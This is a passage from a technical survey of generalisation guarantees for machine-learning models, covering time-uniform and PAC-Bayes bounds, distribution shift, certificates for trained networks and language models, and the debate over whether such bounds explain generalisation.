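P(M_t ≥ 1/delta for some t) ≤ delta.

To prove it, we stop the sequence the first time it reaches 1/delta. The stopped sequence still has an expected value of at most 1, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it reaches 1/delta by delta. Applying Markov's inequality directly to M_n would give the same bound for a single n, so covering all sample sizes at once does not loosen the bound at this step.

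For a fixed predictor and losses in [0,1], take

M_t = exp(lambda·((R(h) − L_1) + ... + (R(h) − L_t)) − lambda² t/8).

Each new record multiplies M_t by a factor whose average is at most 1, by Hoeffding's lemma. With probability at least 1 − delta, then, for every t at once,

R(h) ≤ (average loss on the first t records) + ln(1/delta)/(lambda t) + lambda/8.

If we choose the lambda that gives the smallest margin at 10,000 records, that margin is 0.0122, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a sample size fixed in advance. At 2,500 records the margin is 0.031, against Hoeffding's 0.024, and at 40,000 it is 0.0077, against 0.0061. However long the test runs, the margin never falls below lambda/8 = 0.0061. Averaging M_t over many values of lambda still gives a supermartingale, and the resulting margins do shrink to zero.

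Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, extend the same idea to learned predictors. They average M_t over predictors drawn from the prior, apply Ville's inequality in place of the usual Markov's inequality, and then change measure to the posterior. Catoni's first bound then holds simultaneously for all posteriors and all sample sizes, with no loss at the sample size for which lambda was chosen. For the KL bound of Seeger and Maurer, the proof instead works backwards from large samples to small, and the bound for all sample sizes is looser by a constant factor and a term of order ln ln t.

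The supermartingale bounds also hold without independence. If records depend on earlier ones, R(h) becomes the average of the conditional risks given the past, as in the token-level bound, and the guarantee has the same limitation as that bound.

### When deployment differs from the sample

The change-of-measure inequalities apply to data as well as to predictors. Let P be the distribution that produced the sample, let Q be the distribution that the predictor meets in use, and let f be the loss of a fixed predictor. If the loss lies in [0,1], and its average is p under P and q under Q, then

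kl(q, p) ≤ KL(Q,P),

where kl is again the divergence between two coins. For a right-or-wrong loss this is the event bound, applied to the event that the predictor errs.

Suppose the error rate is 2% under P. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows it to rise to 4.3%, 0.1 nats to 10.9% and 1 nat to 43%. A divergence of 0.1 nats is not large, since moving the mean of one normally distributed marker by 0.45 standard deviations produces it. The worst case of 10.9% is reached when every case that the predictor gets wrong becomes about 5.4 times as frequent and all other cases become slightly rarer.

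More data from P helps little. A test set of 10,000 cases with 200 errors gives an upper limit of 2.25% on the error rate under P and 11.5% under Q. An infinite test set with the same 2% error rate would lower the limit under Q only to 10.9%.

The bound needs a limit on KL(Q,P), which is usually unknown. P and Q are distributions over pairs of case and answer, so the new hospital can use unlabelled records to detect that its patients are different, but not that the same markers now go with different answers. If it treats even a few patients of a kind that could never occur under P, the divergence is infinite. If it has labelled records, it hardly needs the bound, because a direct test on 190 of them gives a margin of 8.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality, as small as the margin from knowing that the shift is 0.1 nats.

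The KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the predictor. Shifting each of a thousand independent features by 0.05 standard deviations gives a divergence of 1.25 nats, which would allow the error rate to rise from 2% to 49%, even if the predictor ignores them all. We can avoid some of this by measuring the divergence between the distributions of a summary that determines the loss, such as the predicted and true answers. But estimating that divergence again requires labelled records from deployment.

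The method is more useful when the density ratio w = Q/P is known, for instance because the shift comes from a change of policy. Then the average of w·L over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q, but the weighted losses can have heavy tails. They are never negative, and their second moment is at most 1 + chi²(Q,P), so the one-sided bound for such losses applies.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 in the sample has a rare condition, and the predictor will be used in a specialist clinic where one patient in five has it, with both groups otherwise unchanged. The weight is 200 for patients with the condition and 0.8 for the rest. With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality for losses between 0 and 200 gives a margin of 245 points. A bound that uses the second moment of the weighted losses, which is at most 40.6, lowers the margin to 16 points. This is still wide because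 the sample contains only about ten patients with the condition.

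## How tight are the guarantees computed for trained networks?

Computing a guarantee for a real network from these theorems requires either a short description of the network or a posterior close to its prior. Ordinary training produces neither, so every useful guarantee so far covers a simplified network, uses extra data, or covers only a small change to a pretrained model.

### Noisy weights and compressed weights

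In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first useful generalisation bounds for networks with many more weights than training records. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, split into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After ordinary training they replaced each weight with a normal distribution centred on its trained value, then adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was also normal, centred on the weights' random initial values. Wide distributions add little to the divergence from the prior, so the method works to the extent that a network still classifies well with noisy weights.

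In *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), Göring, Zhang and colleagues list the result as an upper bound of about 17% on the error of a network with 600 hidden units, compared with a measured error of about 2.5%. The bound applies to a network that draws new random weights for every image, which is not how networks are normally used.

Göring and colleagues also measured how much such noise can reduce accuracy. When they added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a standard image network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 67%. A simpler rule, which compares images by the numbers in the network's last hidden layer and copies the majority label of the nearest training images, kept an accuracy of 84% under the same noise. Most of the damage was therefore in the final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a label.

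Zhou and co-authors (2019) used the description length instead. They removed many weights, rounded the rest and counted the bits needed to store the result. On MNIST this gave an upper limit of about 46% on the error of a network whose measured error was about 1%. The method also gave the first non-vacuous limit for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, but that limit was only a few points below the 99.9% error of uniform guessing. In 2022 Lotfi and co-authors trained networks whose weights all depend, through a fixed random map, on a short list of numbers. This lowered the MNIST limit to 11.6% and gave a limit of 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

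*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares distributions over possible data instead of distributions over weights. It reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for deep convolutional networks with test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%.

### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior centred on random weights is far from any trained network, so the divergence is large. A better prior is centred on a network already trained on some of the records. The empirical risk and n are then calculated from the remaining records only.

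Suppose we have 10,000 records, and the posterior lies 1,000 nats from a prior chosen without data. The square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound then gives a margin of 22.5 percentage points. If we instead use 5,000 of the records to choose the prior, and the divergence falls to 10 nats, the margin drops to 4.2 points, even though the bound is computed on only the remaining 5,000. As a rule of thumb, using half the data to choose the prior tightens the bound if it cuts the divergence by more than half.

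Pérez-Ortiz et al. (2021) built their priors this way and obtained an upper bound of about 2.3% on the error for MNIST, where the measured error was about 1.4%. Their bound also applies to a network with random weights, but it is close enough to the true error to be useful.

When the prior is trained on most of the data, the certificate can be nearly a test-set bound for the prior. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, reused the method of Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors on CIFAR-10, training the prior on 60% or 70% of the training set. The resulting random network had a test error of 11.3% and a limit of 14.0%. Its divergence from the prior was 1.6 nats, so training on the remaining 30% or 40% of the records had hardly changed the network. In the example with 5,000 remaining records, the PAC-Bayes margin at a divergence of zero would be 2.8 points, while Hoeffding's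 inequality gives 1.7 points for a predictor chosen without those records. The PAC-Bayes bound is worth using only if training on the certifying records improves the predictor by more than the difference.

### Certifying the network that people use

Bazinet and colleagues wanted a certificate for an ordinary network f, with no noise, no compression and no change to its training. They train a second, simpler network h, the surrogate, for which a good guarantee is available. Whenever f errs, either h errs too or the two give different answers, so

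R(f) ≤ R(h) + (probability that f and h disagree).

Checking whether two networks disagree needs no labels, so disagreements were counted on unlabelled records that neither network had trained on. The exact binomial limit was then applied to the count. All the reported limits hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate for the deployed network | Limit on MNIST | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
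| Compressed update to a pretrained network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network that depends on few training records (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes network with random weights | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured error of the deployed network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Older methods that apply to an unmodified network gave far looser bounds. On MNIST, the error bound was about 300 million per cent for a method that uses the size of the weights and 86.6% for one that partitions the space of images, while guessing among the ten digits has an error rate of 90%.

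The disagreement term makes the sum loose even when both parts are accurate. Every image that h gets wrong and f gets right counts twice, once as an error of h and once as a disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the limit on the compressed surrogate's error was 20.2%, and disagreement added 14.9 percentage points.

The best surrogate in the table needs hardly any theory beyond that of a held-out test. The random subset determines which records train h, and the rest test it, but f can still train on all of them because the fresh unlabelled records extend h's guarantee to f.

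Göring and colleagues use a similar chain. They split the training set into five parts and, for each part, train a network on the other four. They take that network's last hidden layer and classify each held-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours there. Three rates then bound the deployed network's error:

- how often the neighbours give the wrong label,
- how often the five-part network disagrees with its own neighbours,
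- how often it disagrees with the deployed network on unlabelled images.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With the margins for finite samples, the upper limit on the error is 12.4%, against a measured error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the limit is 44.6% and the measured error 19.4%. The limit can also be uninformative, as with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 that had a limit of 99.3% and a measured error of 37.1%.

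The guarantee would be valid without the neighbours, because the held-out images are fresh for the five-part network too and could test it directly. The network's error is also at most the sum of the first two rates. Göring and colleagues include the neighbours to find out whether the network has arranged its classes cleanly. They also certify nearest-neighbour rules built on frozen pretrained networks, and their best limit on ImageNet is 23.1%, for an error of 20.9%. This is a test-set guarantee for the rule, not for any network's own classifier.

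| Certificate | What it covers | MNIST, error and limit | CIFAR-10, error and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Network with random weights | 2.5%, 17% | |
| Zhou and co-authors, 2019 | Compressed network | 1%, 46% | |
| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | Network with random weights | 1.4%, 2.3% | |
| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | Compressed network | 1%, 11.6% | Limit 58.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, best surrogate | Deployed network | 0.5%, 1.8% | 5.8%, 17.4% |
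| Göring and colleagues, best network | Deployed network | 0.6%, 2.6% | 4.3%, 12.4% |
| Test set of 10,000, exact binomial limit, same networks as the row above | Deployed network | 0.6%, 0.74% | 4.3%, 4.7% |

The last row is the baseline from the discussion of test sets, and no other row comes close to it. The unlabelled images in these experiments came from standard datasets that do have labels, so the direct test was also possible. Surrogates make sense when unlabelled data is plentiful and labels are few.

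The disagreement bound is useful even when neither model has a good certificate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to 4 bits and bounded how often the rounded and original versions classify a product review differently. With the better rounding method for each model, the bound was about 2%. A developer can replace the original with the smaller rounded version knowing that its error rate is at most about two percentage points higher, without knowing either error rate.

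### Language models measured against uniform guessing

For a model that predicts text, a limit is usually considered non-vacuous if it is below the log loss of guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Lotfi and co-authors published the first limits below such a threshold for language model pretraining in 2024. They combined the random map with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes each frozen weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Their limits apply to the compressed model, which predicts text noticeably worse than an ordinary model. They treated blocks of text as the independent records, whereas the later bound works at the level of tokens.

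Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the model itself unchanged and insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They allow only the features that appear in a calibration text, then apply a union bound over all the sets of features they could have allowed. The resulting bound also includes the average change in loss that the autoencoder causes.

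With 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, the limit on loss is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for uniform guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, against 17.97. The measured losses were 7.37 and 6.43 bits, so the penalty added to them makes up about half of each limit. Predicting each token from its overall frequency in English, without using context, would easily beat uniform guessing and would probably beat both limits.

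Most of the penalty comes from how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the possible feature sets. Their "sparse" set for GPT-2 contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, and they bound the number of such sets with a standard formula that gives about 24,600 nats. The exact count is only about 1,050 nats, because it is enough to specify the 177 features left out. Using it reduces the penalty from 7.0 bits to 1.4 and the limit to about 9.3.

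Even that is more than is needed, because the model, the autoencoder and the set of features were all fixed before the test text arrived. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the model directly, with a margin of 0.07 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound would be tighter, but say they aim to explain generalisation through the features.

### Small updates to a frozen model

Compression is much easier when only the change to a pretrained model has to be described, because the pretrained model is part of the decoder, which everyone has in advance, and so adds no bits to the description.

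Lamb and colleagues use this for their language-model safety judges, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They start from TinyLoRA, which derives LoRA's thin matrices from the frozen pretrained weights, puts small fixed random matrices between them and trains only a few coefficients. They share the coefficients within each layer, round each to 2 bits and use one scaling factor for the whole model. The update for an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits, or 10 bytes.

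With so few bits, 792 labelled examples are enough for a certificate. A judge that takes 80 bits and gets 10% of those examples wrong would have a limit of about 27%. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with 300,567 training examples, the penalty is below one percentage point, so the certificates of 16.9% to 22.6% consist almost entirely of training error. Ordinary LoRA updates take between 0.8 and 28 million bits and have a vacuous limit of 100%. Yet their test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, so a developer who wants the certificate has to accept a somewhat worse judge. The certificate also covers only answers from the model that generated the benchmark, in this case Alpaca-7B.

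A prompt is an even smaller change. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched automatically for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. Their prior gives each prompt the probability that a language model assigns to its text after a one-sentence description of the task. A single prompt's divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 17.4 nats for "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 nats for a long prompt optimised for accuracy alone. Akinwande and co-authors used a similar prior in 2023, and with plentiful data their limits were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

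With at most 160 examples, the best upper bound on the error rate from Madras and colleagues is 46.8% at 90% confidence, against a test error of 11.2%. Their other five combinations of prompt and prior gave bounds above 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. They calculated the 46.8% by counting the last term of Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound once instead of twice, and the full formula gives 61%. The KL form gives 37% on the same numbers, so 46.8% is still a valid bound for a fixed sample size. But the search tested promising prompts on more examples than poor ones, so the sample size depended on the results, and none of these bounds allows for that.

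### Four billion parameters and a reward

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compute generalisation guarantees for a model trained by this method, which now produces much of the reasoning ability of language models. The model answers a prompt, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Their base model is Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and their four domains are mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into SQL, the database query language.

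The model's answers are random, and their distribution depends on the update that training chose. To apply Hoeffding's inequality to every possible update, Zhu and colleagues use random numbers whose distribution doesn't depend on the update. They draw one number from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary at each position in the answer. The model divides its scores by the temperature, adds these numbers, and outputs the token with the largest sum.

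This gives each token exactly the right probability. A Gumbel number can be written as −ln E, where E is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution of mean 1. The token with the largest s − ln E, where s is its scaled score, is therefore the one with the smallest E/exp(s). Each E/exp(s) is itself an exponential waiting time with rate exp(s), and the chance that a token's waiting time is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the probability the model assigns to the token.

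With the noise drawn separately, an answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. The rewards of a fixed update are then independent across prompts, and the weighted union bound covers all updates. For n training prompts, k answers to each and an update that takes C bits,

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/sqrt(k)) · sqrt((C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/delta))/(2n)).

The update must have a short encoding, but it can be found by any method. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA update, then train a "student" to imitate it using TinyLoRA, with 16 coefficients in each of 249 places in the model, or 3,984 in all. They round the coefficients to five levels, chosen for each student, and encode the sequence of levels with an arithmetic code. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the coefficients fall on one level near zero,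 so the code is short. Listing the five levels takes 80 bits, and recording the choice of five levels from a grid of ten options takes 4 more.

Measuring accuracy on every prompt would take a lot of compute, so the evaluation uses 4,096 random prompts with 64 answers each, which adds a term for the subsample. The table gives the terms that follow from the published sizes at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

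| Domain | Training prompts | Update, in bits | Length of the update | Random answers | Subsample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text to SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the gap of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the limit. The length of the update is the largest term in every case. In the SQL domain, which has 2.5 million prompts, the subsample term accounts for more than a third of the total, and testing on more prompts would shrink that term.

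The theorem does not count the accuracy that the student loses by being small, which outside SQL is another 6 to 11 points compared with the teacher. Imitation still helps a great deal. Training the 3,984 coefficients directly on the reward gave guarantees 15 points lower on average, and ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous ones.

An accuracy limit above zero is technically informative, but it means little if the model could already do the task. Zhu and colleagues find that the limits lie 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. For SQL they also report the reward used in training, which runs from −1 to 1. The base model averages 0.04, the student 0.64, and the limit is 0.56. The reward's range is twice as wide as that of accuracy, which doubles every penalty in the table and would put the limit nearer 0.52, still far above the base model.

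### Had the base model already seen the prompts?

The theorem assumes that the base model was fixed independently of the sample of prompts. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether this holds for Qwen3.5, which appeared in February 2026 and whose pretraining data are not public. Their mathematics prompts come from a public collection of 2024, and their general-knowledge set includes older, well-known benchmarks, so Qwen3.5 may well have trained on many of these prompts together with their answers.

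If so, the proof fails at its first step, which assumes that each fixed update has the same expected reward on the training prompts as on new ones. A model that has memorised some answers scores higher on the prompts it has seen, even with no update. The description length measures only the update, so it does not correct for this.

Suppose the base model had memorised the answers to 20% of the training prompts, and the student solves half of the others. Its measured accuracy is 60%, and subtracting a penalty of 8 points gives a guaranteed minimum of 52%. Its accuracy on new prompts is only 50%, so the guarantee is false. With 10% memorised, the measured accuracy is 55% and the guaranteed minimum is 47%. This guarantee holds, but only because the penalty happens to be larger than the 5 points that memorisation adds to the measured accuracy. More training prompts would make the problem worse,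 because the penalty would shrink and the inflation would not.

The base model's low scores are weak evidence against heavy memorisation, because training partly teaches the model to put its answers in the format that the checking program accepts. A base model could have memorised an answer and still get no reward for it until it learns the format.

Lamb and colleagues explain that the theorem requires the base model to be independent of the certification sample. The model may still have learned a great deal about the distribution behind the sample, which is why small updates are enough. They know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the judges' training data. Overlap would also do no harm if the base model had seen an entire public collection and the sample were a random part of it, because the sampled prompts would be no more familiar to the model than the rest. The guarantee would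 then be valid for that collection, which the model has already seen, but would not cover the new prompts that users will write.

Testing on prompts written after the base model's pretraining ended would settle the question. Zhu and colleagues already have a theorem for this, which they use to test students on domains they were not trained on. If the update is chosen without the new prompts, the bound needs no penalty for the update's length and becomes an ordinary test-set bound. All twelve of their cross-domain bounds were non-vacuous, and nine were above the base model's accuracy.

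## Do these guarantees explain why networks generalise?

A test on 10,000 fresh records can certify a network's accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it doesn't explain why the network does well on unseen records. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call such a test a measurement after the fact. They want a generalisation bound to predict how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and help people design better ones, as a scientific theory would.

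Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, say that a bound that explains generalisation should be small, apply to the network that ordinary training produces, and change with width and depth as the true gap between training and test error does. It should also grow when more training labels are wrong, and fall with more data as fast as the true gap does. Each bound they surveyed met only some of these conditions.

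### The same network can fit noise

The condition about wrong labels comes from an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and co-authors. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but misclassified 90% of new images, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same networks had low training error and low test error.

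A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the sample size is the same for the true labels and the random labels. Since the gap on the random labels is 90 points, the bound must be at least 90 points for the true labels too. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but these are the same in both cases. It is also close to its maximum, because networks that can match random labels perfectly can also match random signs.

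Gradient descent reaching only a small, simple part of the class can't explain the results, because it also found the networks that fitted the noise. Explicit regularisation doesn't account for the results either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate, that test accuracy on the true labels fell only slightly when the experimenters switched off three common methods for preventing overfitting.

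Label noise in real data causes a related difficulty. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, no predictor can have a population risk below 5%. A network that fits every training label then has a gap of at least 5 percentage points between its training error and its population risk, however much data it is trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap become vacuous. That is too strong, because a bound of 6% on the risk would still be useful. But no bound on the gap that shrinks to zero as n grows can hold for such a network.

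### A class that contains only good predictors

A bound can avoid the random-label argument by using a smaller class that depends on the data. Many theorists tried this after 2016, for instance by considering only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter tested how such bounds change with sample size by training five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of one. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like n^0.4, and two published bounds grew like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error to about 37% of its former value and makes the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

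They then asked whether any choice of class could work, however clever, and built an example in which none does. Each record has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two blocks of features:

- The signal block is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/sqrt(n).
- The noise block z has D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is almost exactly 32. It has nothing to do with the label.

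A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each record. Each step adds the record's features, multiplied by its label y, to the weights. The final signal weights are 2n·u, and the final noise weights are the sum of all the y_i·z_i. The classifier is right on a record when y times the record's score is positive.

For n = 10,000 and D = 10.24 million, the two blocks contribute to this product as follows.

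| Record | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training record | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training record with its noise block reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about 3 in 100,000 new records, but it misclassifies every reversed record. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the sample of reversed records, S', is exactly as likely as the training sample, S.

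A uniform convergence bound with delta = 0.05 may exclude a set of samples with total probability at most 5%. On every other sample, it must hold for every predictor in the class. The smallest class we could use contains only the classifiers that training returns on those other samples. S and S' each fall in the excluded set with probability at most 5%, so both fall outside it for at least 90% of draws. The class then contains the classifier trained on S, and the bound must hold for that classifier on S'. Its population risk is 0.00003 and its empirical risk on S' is 1, so the bound is at least 0.9999, even though practically every classifier in the class is nearly perfect.

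The failure is in the harmless direction, because a guarantee goes wrong when a predictor looks better on the sample than it is, and this classifier looks far worse on S' than it is. The one-sided gap R(h) − R_emp(h) stays below about 0.00003 throughout the class because the risk itself does. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but the standard tools are in effect two-sided. Rademacher complexity doesn't change when we reverse all the random signs, so the same number limits how much too good and how much too bad a predictor can look. In this example it is nearly 1/2, which gives a margin of at least about 95 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too, and they knew of no easy way to make any of these tools purely one-sided.

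A trained neural network can behave similarly. In another experiment, the two classes lay on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. A network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell steadily as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 records. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample again had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The network's decision boundary was in the right place for most points but bent around each training point. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions, which hardly affect new data but prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. They leave open whether explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, would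 remove the problem.

### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a slightly different predictor. Let h be the learned predictor and Q a surrogate, which may be random. Then the average gap of h is the sum of three averages:

E[R(h) − R_emp(h)] = E[R(h) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R_emp(Q)] + E[R_emp(Q) − R_emp(h)].

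The surrogate should have about the same population risk as h but belong to a class where uniform convergence holds. It may fit the training data worse than h does, and the last term accounts for that.

One of their examples imitates the reversed samples. Each record is a string of 1,000 bits, and the label shows whether more than half of them are 1. The learned predictor is wrong only on the opposites of its training records (the same strings with every bit flipped), except where an opposite is itself a training record. A new record is almost never one of these opposites, so the risk is practically zero. But a sample made up entirely of opposites is as likely as the original sample, and the predictor fails on all of it.

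Negrea and colleagues construct the surrogate by discarding the first k bits of every training record and redrawing them at random for each new case. This leaves the average population risk unchanged. On the sample of opposites, the surrogate errs only when the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which happens with probability about 2^(−k). With 10,000 records and k = 30, or 3% of each record, their bound on the average gap of the original predictor is 0.05 percentage points, whereas the bound without discarding any bits is vacuous.

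This example is easy, because a direct count of the opposites already shows that the risk is tiny. Their other example is linear regression with more features than records and noisy labels. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels exactly. Its training error is 0, and under suitable conditions on the features its risk approaches the noise variance, so the gap never vanishes. The surrogate is the vector that the same learner would find if the labels had no noise. The gap shrinks to zero uniformly for these surrogates, and a separate calculation bounds how much the noise adds to the risk. The result essentially matches a risk bound that Bartlett and co-authors had found by other means. An earlier version of the paper claimed the result under weaker conditions, but a reader found an error.

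Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this approach. In their linear example, we could set the noise weights to zero and get a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but they object that this wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues have the more modest aim of separating the part of the gap that uniform convergence explains from the part that needs another argument. They also warn that the method can become circular. If the surrogate retains no information about the data, the last term equals the gap we wanted to bound, and if it retains all of it, the middle term does. The approach therefore explains something only when the particular surrogate has a natural meaning, as the noise-free fit does.

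### Can one formula be tight for every network?

Researchers have proposed many other quantities that might predict the gap, such as the size of the weights, the margin by which a network classifies its training records, and how much its error grows when we perturb its weights. Jiang and co-authors compared more than a dozen such bounds experimentally in 2020. According to Gastpar and colleagues, the comparison showed that none was uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues then proved that no bound that depends only on the sample and the returned predictor can be uniformly tight when the class of predictors is large relative to the sample.

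The argument compares two learners whose risks differ although their predictors have the same distribution given the sample. Take d inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways, draw the data uniformly from them, and let the true labelling be random. A sample of d/2 records reveals at most half of the labels. One learner happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, so its risk is 0. The other flips a coin for every label it has not seen, so its risk is at least about 1/4. In both cases the returned predictor is a random labelling that agrees with the sample, so any formula that uses only the predictor and the sample has the same distribution of answers for both learners. For at least one of the learners, the formula's answer must therefore differ from the true risk by at least about 1/8 at least half the time.

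A bound may also use knowledge of the algorithm, which helps in some cases. For example, Hoeffding's inequality is tight for a learner that ignores its data. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that such knowledge can't help in every case, because an algorithm that learns some problems well from few records will look just as successful on certain problems where it fails.

Their main example uses parity rules. Each record is a string of d bits, and its label indicates whether the number of 1s in some unknown set of positions is odd. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the learner's risk is either 0 or 1/2. With fewer than d records, several rules fit the sample, so the learner must prefer some to others. Suppose it returns a rule from a favoured family whenever one fits. If the true rule belongs to the family, the learner often finds it. If not, some rule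 in the family may still fit by chance, and this cannot be detected from the sample. For deterministic learners of this kind with at least six records, every estimate of the risk can be wrong by 25 percentage points or more at least 32% of the time, even with complete knowledge of the algorithm. With eleven possible labels instead of two, the estimate can be off by 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

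Gastpar and colleagues write that the extent to which their theorems apply to published bounds is a matter of debate. Their definition of overparameterisation requires that no algorithm could learn every distribution under consideration from n records, and someone might deny that this fits real problems. Uniform tightness might also seem unimportant, since anyone who computes a bound for a particular network can easily check whether it is tight. Gastpar and colleagues advise authors to state the distributions or algorithms for which they expect a bound to be tight.

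The certificates for trained networks are consistent with these theorems because each certificate concerns one network on one dataset. But the theorems limit what a tight certificate can explain, because some of its tightness must come from how well a choice made beforehand, such as the prior or the code for describing networks, fits the problem.

### Where a PAC-Bayes guarantee gets its strength

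Picard-Weibel and colleagues make this point about PAC-Bayes, using their result that the best guarantee usually depends only on how much weight the prior gives to each level of empirical risk. The guarantee must be vacuous for random labels, so a good guarantee for true labels requires a prior that already gives much more weight to networks that fit the true labels than to networks that fit random ones. The explanation of generalisation then lies in whatever made the prior so well suited to real data.

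For MNIST, with 60,000 images and a target of 1.5% error, their calculation for Catoni's first bound requires a prior weight of about 5 · 10^(−11) on predictors with less than 1% training error. This is a strict requirement. A prior that guesses every label at random gives such predictors a weight below 10^(−50,000). A prior that already sorts the images perfectly into the ten digits, and only guesses which group is which digit, gives perfect predictors a weight of about 3 · 10^(−7), which is enough. If it instead sorts them into 20 pure groups, two for each digit, and gives each group a random digit, the weight falls to 10^(−20), which is far too little. The usual prior gives a network random normal weights, and when the network is very deep and wide, its output then hardly depends on the image.

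Developers of PAC-Bayes certificates train the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues took fourteen published certificates of this kind and computed a test-set bound for the network at the centre of each prior, using the data that had not trained it. The test-set bound was lower in thirteen cases. For a convolutional network on MNIST it was 1.20%, against 1.55% for the certificate, and for a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 it was 15.6%, against 16.7%. The exception was a dataset on electricity prices, where the test-set bound was 22.9% and the certificate 22.3%. In such experiments the posterior barely moves from the prior, so nearly all the learning happens before the theorem is applied, and the certificate confirms that the network generalises without explaining why.

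### The case that a preference for simplicity is the explanation

Priors that don't use the data test the theory better, and Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the theory passes this test. On this view, the random-label experiment refuted only bounds that depend on the size of the class of predictors. A learner with a very large class can still generalise if it has a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some predictors over others that rules none of them out.

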